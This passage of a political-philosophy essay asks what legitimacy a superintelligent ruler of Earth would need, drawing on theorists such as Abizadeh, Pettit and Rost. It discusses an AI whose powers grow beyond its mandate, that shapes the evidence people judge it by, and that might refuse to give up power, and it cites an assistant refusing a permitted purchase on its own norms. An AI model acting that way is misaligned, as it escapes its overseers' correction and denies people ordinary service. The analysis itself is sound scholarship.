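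The faster the settlers travel, the more a head start helps them. Suppose they leave at 80% of the speed of light, and ten years later the ruler sends a probe after them at 90%. The settlers are then eight light years ahead, and the probe gains a tenth of a light year each year, so it catches them after 80 years by Earth's clocks. If they leave at 99% and the probe follows at 99.9%, catching them takes 1,100 years. A ruler determined to send the probe would still have power over the settlers in the first case, and perhaps over their distant descendants in the second. If it let them go permanently, they would be like López-Guerra's expatriates and have no claim to a say in Earth's laws.

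People who left on a ship would still be ruled. As Cockell puts it, escaping external tyranny does not mean escaping internal tyranny. A child born on the ship could not get off it, and she would have a claim to a say in the captain's rules for the same reason that the nurse in East Berlin had a claim to a say in East Germany's.

Whether the ruler would let the ship leave depends partly on what kind of ruler it is. The subjects of a full governor have a claim to a say in how it rules, even if they can leave, so the no-change argument is sound for them. If the governor grounds the ship, they also have a claim to a say in that decision, by the further-wrong argument.

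A minimal enforcer may have the strongest motive to ground the ship, since the settlers could build forbidden weapons once they were out of reach. Everyone on Earth would then live under a ban on leaving, which is hard to call minor. Losing the exit is also most likely to change who counts under this kind of ruler. On Abizadeh's account, everyone counted even when they could leave. Miller's test might exclude most people while the bans were few, but excluding them is much harder to defend once they cannot escape a ruler that could add more bans.

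Under a deferring ruler, a human assembly would make the decision, and everyone would have a claim to take part. Most voters would not want to live on a starship. They could forbid the journey and lose almost nothing, while the few who wanted to go would have to spend the rest of their lives under whatever else the majority decided.

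## What those counted are owed: a justification, a vote or control

If everyone on Earth counts because the ruler has power over them all, we still need to know what they are owed. A woman in Quito might be owed laws she could reasonably accept, a vote on those laws, or real control over the ruler that enforces them. A benevolent ruler could give her acceptable laws without giving her a vote or control.

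### The enlightened autocrat

Suppose the ruler rations water from a river that runs through three countries, and farmers upstream get less than they want. In Abizadeh's terms, a hypothetical justification only has to show that the decision treats each farmer as free and equal, while an actual justification requires that the farmers be able to take part in the decision, directly or through representatives.

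An enlightened autocrat can offer its subjects only a hypothetical justification. Few human autocrats have stayed enlightened for long, but a superintelligence might be able to offer such a justification for every law it made. It could know each farmer's soil, debts and health, and it might divide the river's water among them more fairly than any parliament would.

The ruler might even predict how the farmers would vote after months of well-informed discussion, and then enact that result without holding a vote. The justification is still hypothetical because nobody has taken part, even though this looks closer to democracy. The farmers would have to trust the ruler about what they would have decided.

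Abizadeh mentions two reasons why actual participation might matter, and his argument works with either. Participation may protect people's autonomy against those in power, a view scholars have found in Machiavelli. Or, as in Rousseau, it may matter in itself, because people can reconcile coercion with autonomy only if they can see their laws as ones they made themselves. A reliably kind ruler would weaken the first reason, provided that people could tell it was reliable, but would not affect the second.

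If a father insists on managing his grown daughter's bank account, she has a complaint even when he makes her richer, because the decisions should be hers. She can solve this by running the account herself, but farmers who share a river can't each have sole control of it. An equal share in the decisions may be the closest each farmer can get.

One might object that a single vote among billions is too small to make anyone the author of anything. Miller compares voting to joining 100,000 other people in a successful demonstration against fossil fuels, where each person's contribution is tiny but it can still matter to them that they did it together. This is plausible for people who care about politics. Miller admits that others are content with an entirely private life, and they might be happy with an enlightened autocrat.

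### Critics who deny that coercion earns a vote

Several philosophers think that people can be subject to coercion without being entitled to a vote. Ben Saunders argues for this in *Immigration, Rights and Democracy* (2011; summarised on PhilArchive). He also argues that democratic requirements give no practical guidance until we bring in other values, such as rights. For example, if a prisoner has a right not to be tortured, a fair vote that included him would not make torturing him acceptable.

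Abizadeh could accept the point about torture, since he treats democratic legitimacy as one requirement among others. The disagreement is about why the prisoner should have a vote at all. Abizadeh allows that the democratic principle may rest on other grounds, so Saunders's argument, if it succeeds, removes only one of the reasons for giving the ruler's subjects a vote.

Wellman (2011), in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, also questions whether coercion is legitimate only if everyone coerced shares democratic control over it. He argues from freedom of association that the citizens of a legitimate state may refuse to let someone join them, just as individuals may refuse to marry someone. Abizadeh, in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion*, replies to this kind of argument that freedom of association protects people from being forced into an association but does not entitle them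 to use force on others to prevent an unwelcome one.

A ruler of the whole Earth has no outsiders trying to join, and it has forced everyone into a single political association. The argument about association therefore supports the ruler's subjects instead of the ruler. A religious community that wants as little as possible to do with the rest of humanity could appeal to the same protection that Abizadeh accepts. That protection would not exempt the community from a ban on mass killing, but it is a good reason to let the community run its own schools.

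Some people defend border control by claiming that citizens own their territory. Abizadeh replies, as he did about Miller's house, that property laws themselves need a democratic justification. The same reply would apply if the ruler's builders claimed that they own the machine and may do as they like with it. Whether anyone may own a machine that governs everybody is a question of property law, and everybody would be subject to the answer.

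A blunter objection is that democratic legitimacy is morally irrelevant. On this view, the fact that a border is "democratically illegitimate" gives us no reason to think that enforcing it is wrong or violates anyone's rights. Maxime Lepoutre (2016; summarised on PhilArchive) holds that everyone subjected to coercive political power is entitled to an equal say in exercising it. That would make it wrong to leave people out, but Lepoutre is asserting the connection between democratic legitimacy and people's rights that the critic denies.

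The critic is right that coercion without democratic legitimacy is not always wrong. An unelected colonial governor may send troops to stop a lynching. Abizadeh concedes that coercion can sometimes be legitimate without democratic legitimacy, but he thinks this creates "dynamic duties" to make democratic legitimacy possible later. A ruler that seized power to stop a nuclear war might have such duties. Its subjects could accept the seizure and still demand a share of power once the danger had passed, but nobody could make the ruler give it to them.

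James offers a more developed alternative, based on the philosopher Allen Buchanan's work. Buchanan distinguishes political legitimacy, the moral justification for making and enforcing laws, from political authority, which also obliges people to obey them. A state can become legitimate by protecting human rights, since people have no right against being forced to do what justice already requires of them. Democracy adds authority, because citizens who have each had an equal say in who governs owe it to one another to obey the law.

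A ruler that stopped wars and murders would do well by this standard, at least at first. James uses the theory to deny that states need worldwide approval for their borders, because global democracy becomes necessary only once there is a global state. But the ruler is in effect a global state. Buchanan holds that legitimacy requires democracy where the institutions for democratic approval are available, and a superintelligence able to count eight billion votes would have little excuse for lacking them. So although James rejects Abizadeh's conclusion that borders need worldwide approval, his reasoning implies that the ruler would need it.

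James reserves votes for people whom a state coerces indefinitely, because they need a way to keep approving or rejecting the laws for as long as the laws apply to them. A refugee who will soon move on should at least be able to expect reasons that treat her as free and equal.

### Influence without control

If a full governor asked everyone's opinion each month and nearly always followed it, its subjects would have a great deal of influence. But Pettit would say they lacked control, because the governor could start ignoring them at any time.

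Pettit argues that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it. In *On the People's Terms*, he requires that everyone have equal access to influence and that this influence push the government in a direction they can all accept. The influence must also not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. States can meet this last condition, roughly, because strikes, protests and mutinies can force a government to listen, but nothing could force the ruler to listen.

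A ruler that defers to people's decisions gives them control only if something other than its own goodwill keeps it obedient. If it enforces what they decide only because it wants to, it could change its mind, just as the consulting governor could.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that better voting arrangements would not be enough, because theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost tests this on an imaginary superintelligence that is far more constrained than the ruler supposed here. It has a limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and existing governments keep all their other powers. Humans can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes it tries to do its job. It still fails four of six tests for structural reasons, meaning the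 failures would persist however people built it.

| Test | The main difficulty | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People cannot follow its reasons | New theory |
| Non-domination | It could interfere at will, whatever the rules say | New theory |
| Subsidiarity (keeping power as local as possible) | Its responsibilities tend to grow | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |
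| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its work | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | Nobody has shown how to guarantee it | Technical progress, perhaps |

Rost counts the first four as structural failures and the last two as contingent on current technology. The classification is a little untidy, as Rost more or less admits, because accountability has a structural difficulty too. Legislators may not fully understand a central bank's reasoning, but they can question its governor and appoint a different one, so one check can make up for the weakness of another. With a superintelligence, all the checks weaken together, because people cannot follow its reasoning, judge its answers to their questions or be confident that a penalty would work.

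The legitimacy problem depends on whether the reasoning behind a decision is hidden or impossible for anyone to understand. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a program that predicted whether offenders would commit further crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. Disclosing the method might have solved that problem. Publishing a superintelligence's reasoning will not help if no human can follow it.

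This problem seems less serious for a minimal enforcer than Rost's argument implies. Anyone can understand why a ruler would ban mass killing, even if they cannot understand how it detects plots. The problem returns when the enforcer closes a particular laboratory and the only evidence is a calculation that its biologists cannot check. A full governor would make decisions like this about schools, wages and medicine every day.

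People could perhaps judge the ruler by its results, as patients judge surgeons without understanding surgery. Rost finds this more promising and connects it with Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But patients can compare surgeons and get a second opinion. If the ruler reported that its school reforms had made children happier, it would also have shaped the schools, the children and perhaps the surveys, and there would be no country without the reforms for comparison.

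### Who chooses the ruler's values

People might have more control if they could decide what the ruler values before it took power. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the people affected should choose an AI's norms democratically or leave them to experts in ethics. They examine the argument that a democratic choice would prevent illegitimate coercion, and find that it requires four claims:

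1. An AI's norms can be a means of coercing people.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Leaving the norms to experts could not prevent the illegitimate coercion.

For today's AI systems, the first claim is often false. Steingrüber and Baum describe an assistant that refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it. The assistant does not coerce its owner if she can easily use another one or go to the shop herself, just as a supermarket that stocks only vegan food does not coerce its customers. Supporters of experts can therefore answer the fourth claim by ensuring that people always have several differently designed AIs to choose from.

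This answer is not available under the ruler. If the ruler stops people from buying meat, they cannot turn to another ruler or to a butcher beyond its reach. The lack of exit makes the first claim much easier to defend and removes one of the experts' two replies to the fourth. It also rules out part of the solution that Steingrüber and Baum favour, which combines expert judgement and public participation with safeguards against AI monopolies.

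The experts could also reply that they can use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule is to give each moral view a weight and choose the option with the highest weighted score. Suppose the experts think there is a 90% chance that eating meat is fine and a 10% chance that it is seriously wrong. Allowing it scores +1 if it is fine and −20 if it is wrong, while banning it scores 0 either way. The weighted score for allowing it is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, so under this rule the experts would ban eating meat even though they think it is probably fine.

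A herder in Mongolia could read this calculation and still object to the scores, which someone else chose. The calculation might be a good hypothetical justification, but it would not give him a say. Steingrüber and Baum think that anyone who defends democratic alignment must either criticise such rules or explain why they provide the wrong kind of justification. Abizadeh's distinction gives one explanation, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks good reasons are enough.

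The third claim also has difficulties. People must justify the rules of the vote before the vote can justify anything, which is close to Whelan's regress. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to regulate an AI effectively. That would be a serious problem for a full governor, which needs rules on marriage, work and education. It would be less serious for a minimal enforcer, which may need only a short list of prohibitions that nearly everyone accepts.

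### A lasting majority

Suppose people control a deferring ruler by majority vote. The majority can then coerce the minority through the ruler. If votes split 60% to 40%, it matters a great deal whether the same people lose each time.

If 100 decisions all split 60 to 40, and people's opinions on different questions are unrelated, each person can expect to win about 60 times. But if the world is divided into two camps that always vote as blocs, people in the larger camp win all 100 decisions and people in the smaller camp win none. In the table's middle row, the camps vote as blocs on 30 questions, and opinions on the other 70 are unrelated to camp.

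| Decisions on which the camps vote as blocs | Expected wins for someone in the larger camp | Expected wins for someone in the smaller camp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 72 | 42 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The average person wins 60 decisions in every row. A ruler that checked only how many people were satisfied with each decision could not tell a world where everyone sometimes loses from one where 3.2 billion people always lose.

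Abizadeh does not regard the last case as democratic. He says his requirement of freedom and equality rules out simple majority voting in which an entrenched majority imposes laws on an entrenched minority "without deliberative reasons". Miller likewise holds that a group is not self-determining if one section enacts its preferred policies without conceding anything to the rest. He adds that people must largely agree on who belongs to the group. Catalan secessionists, for example, think that Catalonia, not Spain, is the people that should decide. That is their main complaint, rather than a lack of democracy in Spain, so more Spanish elections would not satisfy them.

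Catalans can at least campaign for independence or move to France. People who lose votes in existing states also benefit from imperfect enforcement. When the United States prohibited alcohol in 1920, millions of people kept drinking, and their disobedience helped bring about repeal in 1933. A ruler that enforced every vote completely would have closed every illegal bar immediately. Under an inescapable ruler of this kind, the outvoted could not leave, secede or quietly disobey, so the majority would have little reason to compromise.

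Some minorities might therefore prefer an unelected full governor that merely consulted them. A small community of Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, might trust a kind governor, but not the rest of humanity, to let them refuse blood transfusions. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks people are owed control, because a vote gives each Witness an equal share of control but could leave them worse off than an autocrat would.

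### Local powers, vetoes and unequal votes

The oldest remedy is to let different places decide for themselves. Abizadeh gives two arguments for this. The subsidiarity argument is that people have more control in smaller units, so the smallest unit that can handle a matter effectively should decide it. The minority-protection argument is that separate jurisdictions let more people live under institutions that reflect their values.

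Suppose the world has two regions with equal populations. For every 100 people worldwide, region A has 45 from the larger camp and 5 from the smaller one, while region B has 15 from the larger camp and 35 from the smaller. In a worldwide vote, 60 people get what they want. If each region decides for itself, 80 do, 45 in A and 35 in B.

Twenty people still lose, including 15 in region B who would have won a worldwide vote. Those 15 might move to A, since people can still move between regions. But movement can also destroy the arrangement. If 21 of the larger camp's members moved from A to B, they and the 15 already there would outnumber the smaller camp by 36 to 35, and the larger camp would control both regions. Abizadeh accepts that, to prevent this, some entrenched minorities may need a limited power to close their borders.

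The lack of external exit strengthens the case for local powers, because they are the nearest available substitute for a country of one's own, but it also makes those powers harder to protect. Rost describes three ways in which a superintelligence's responsibilities might grow. Local governments might hand over more tasks because it performs them so well. An emergency might require it to exceed its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards if it succeeded. Many problems also have no clear boundary, so a question about one valley's farming becomes a question about the climate.

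The European Union has a procedure for resisting this kind of growth. If enough national parliaments object within eight weeks that a proposed law should be left to the member states, the European Commission must review the proposal, but may still go ahead with it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on strikes and the Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because governments did not support the proposal. A valley council objecting to the ruler would need a stronger procedure.

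Vetoes give minorities more protection, but what they protect depends on which rules apply when people can't agree. If the ruler enforces nothing until both camps consent, the smaller camp can block any new prohibition. If the ruler already enforces 10,000 rules, the larger camp can veto the repeal of any of them. A veto could also block a ban on a dangerous new weapon.

In a state, a minority can sometimes win concessions by threatening to secede, a kind of informal veto. A minority under the ruler cannot make that threat, so it has a stronger claim to a formal veto. But if one group used its veto recklessly, the others could not break away either. This is a reason to limit each group's veto to matters that mainly concern the group itself, such as its language or worship, rather than let it block worldwide rules.

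Another option is to give people more say when they have more at stake, as Abizadeh proposes for borders. In the example of the two camps, the weights would have to vary between decisions, because giving every member of the smaller camp slightly more than 1.5 votes on everything would let that camp win all 100. Suppose 25 of the decisions matter much more to the smaller camp, and its members have two votes each on those. They win these 25 by 80 votes to 60 and lose the other 75. The average number of wins per person falls from 60 to 55, but that may be acceptable if losing those 25 would have ruined people's lives.

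If votes were weighted by stakes, everyone would have a motive to exaggerate theirs, and letting the ruler judge those stakes would be risky. The lack of exit gives some support to unequal votes, because people who would otherwise have left have more at stake in the rules. But their extra votes should probably apply only to the decisions that would have driven them out.

### Revoking the ruler's mandate

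The lack of exit strengthens the case for a power to revoke the ruler's mandate more than the case for any of the other remedies. A local council, a veto or an extra vote is of little use if the ruler can ignore it without consequence. If people could end the mandate, the ruler would have a reason to respect those arrangements, and its subjects would no longer depend entirely on its goodwill.

The voting rule also matters. In a world that always splits 60 to 40, a simple majority would never revoke the mandate of a ruler that served the majority well. If the mandate lapsed every ten years unless two-thirds of voters renewed it, the minority could end it, so the majority would need to offer some of the minority acceptable terms. The same rule would also let 34% of voters end a ban on mass killing. Most of the ruler's powers could lapse this way while a few basic prohibitions took a larger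 vote to end. That would reduce the danger, but people who objected to those prohibitions would have less control over them.

A more basic problem is whether the power would work at all. Rome's early dictators held office for at most six months, and according to tradition Cincinnatus resigned sixteen days after his appointment in 458 BC. Rost points out that such men were not vastly more capable than everyone else and lived among people who could punish them for staying on. A superintelligence might give up power because it was designed to want to, because a physical restraint forced it to, or because it concluded that it should. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first two, and the third would leave the decision with the ruler.

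If a physical restraint did work, the ruler would no longer be completely irresistible. People could stop it by following the agreed procedure, though no one could do so alone or by force. Pettit's idea of control probably requires at least this much. But the restraint would also create a strong incentive to capture the procedure, since whoever controlled the restraint could threaten the ruler and, through it, everyone else.

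People would also need to be able to live without the ruler. One of Rost's tests is whether the rest of the government could keep working if the superintelligence failed or had to be switched off. Suppose that after fifty years the ruler runs the power grids, the hospitals and most of the farms, and few people remember how to run them. People might still have a working procedure for revoking its mandate, but millions could die if they used it. To keep the procedure usable, they would have to go on training engineers, doctors and judges to do work that the ruler could do better.
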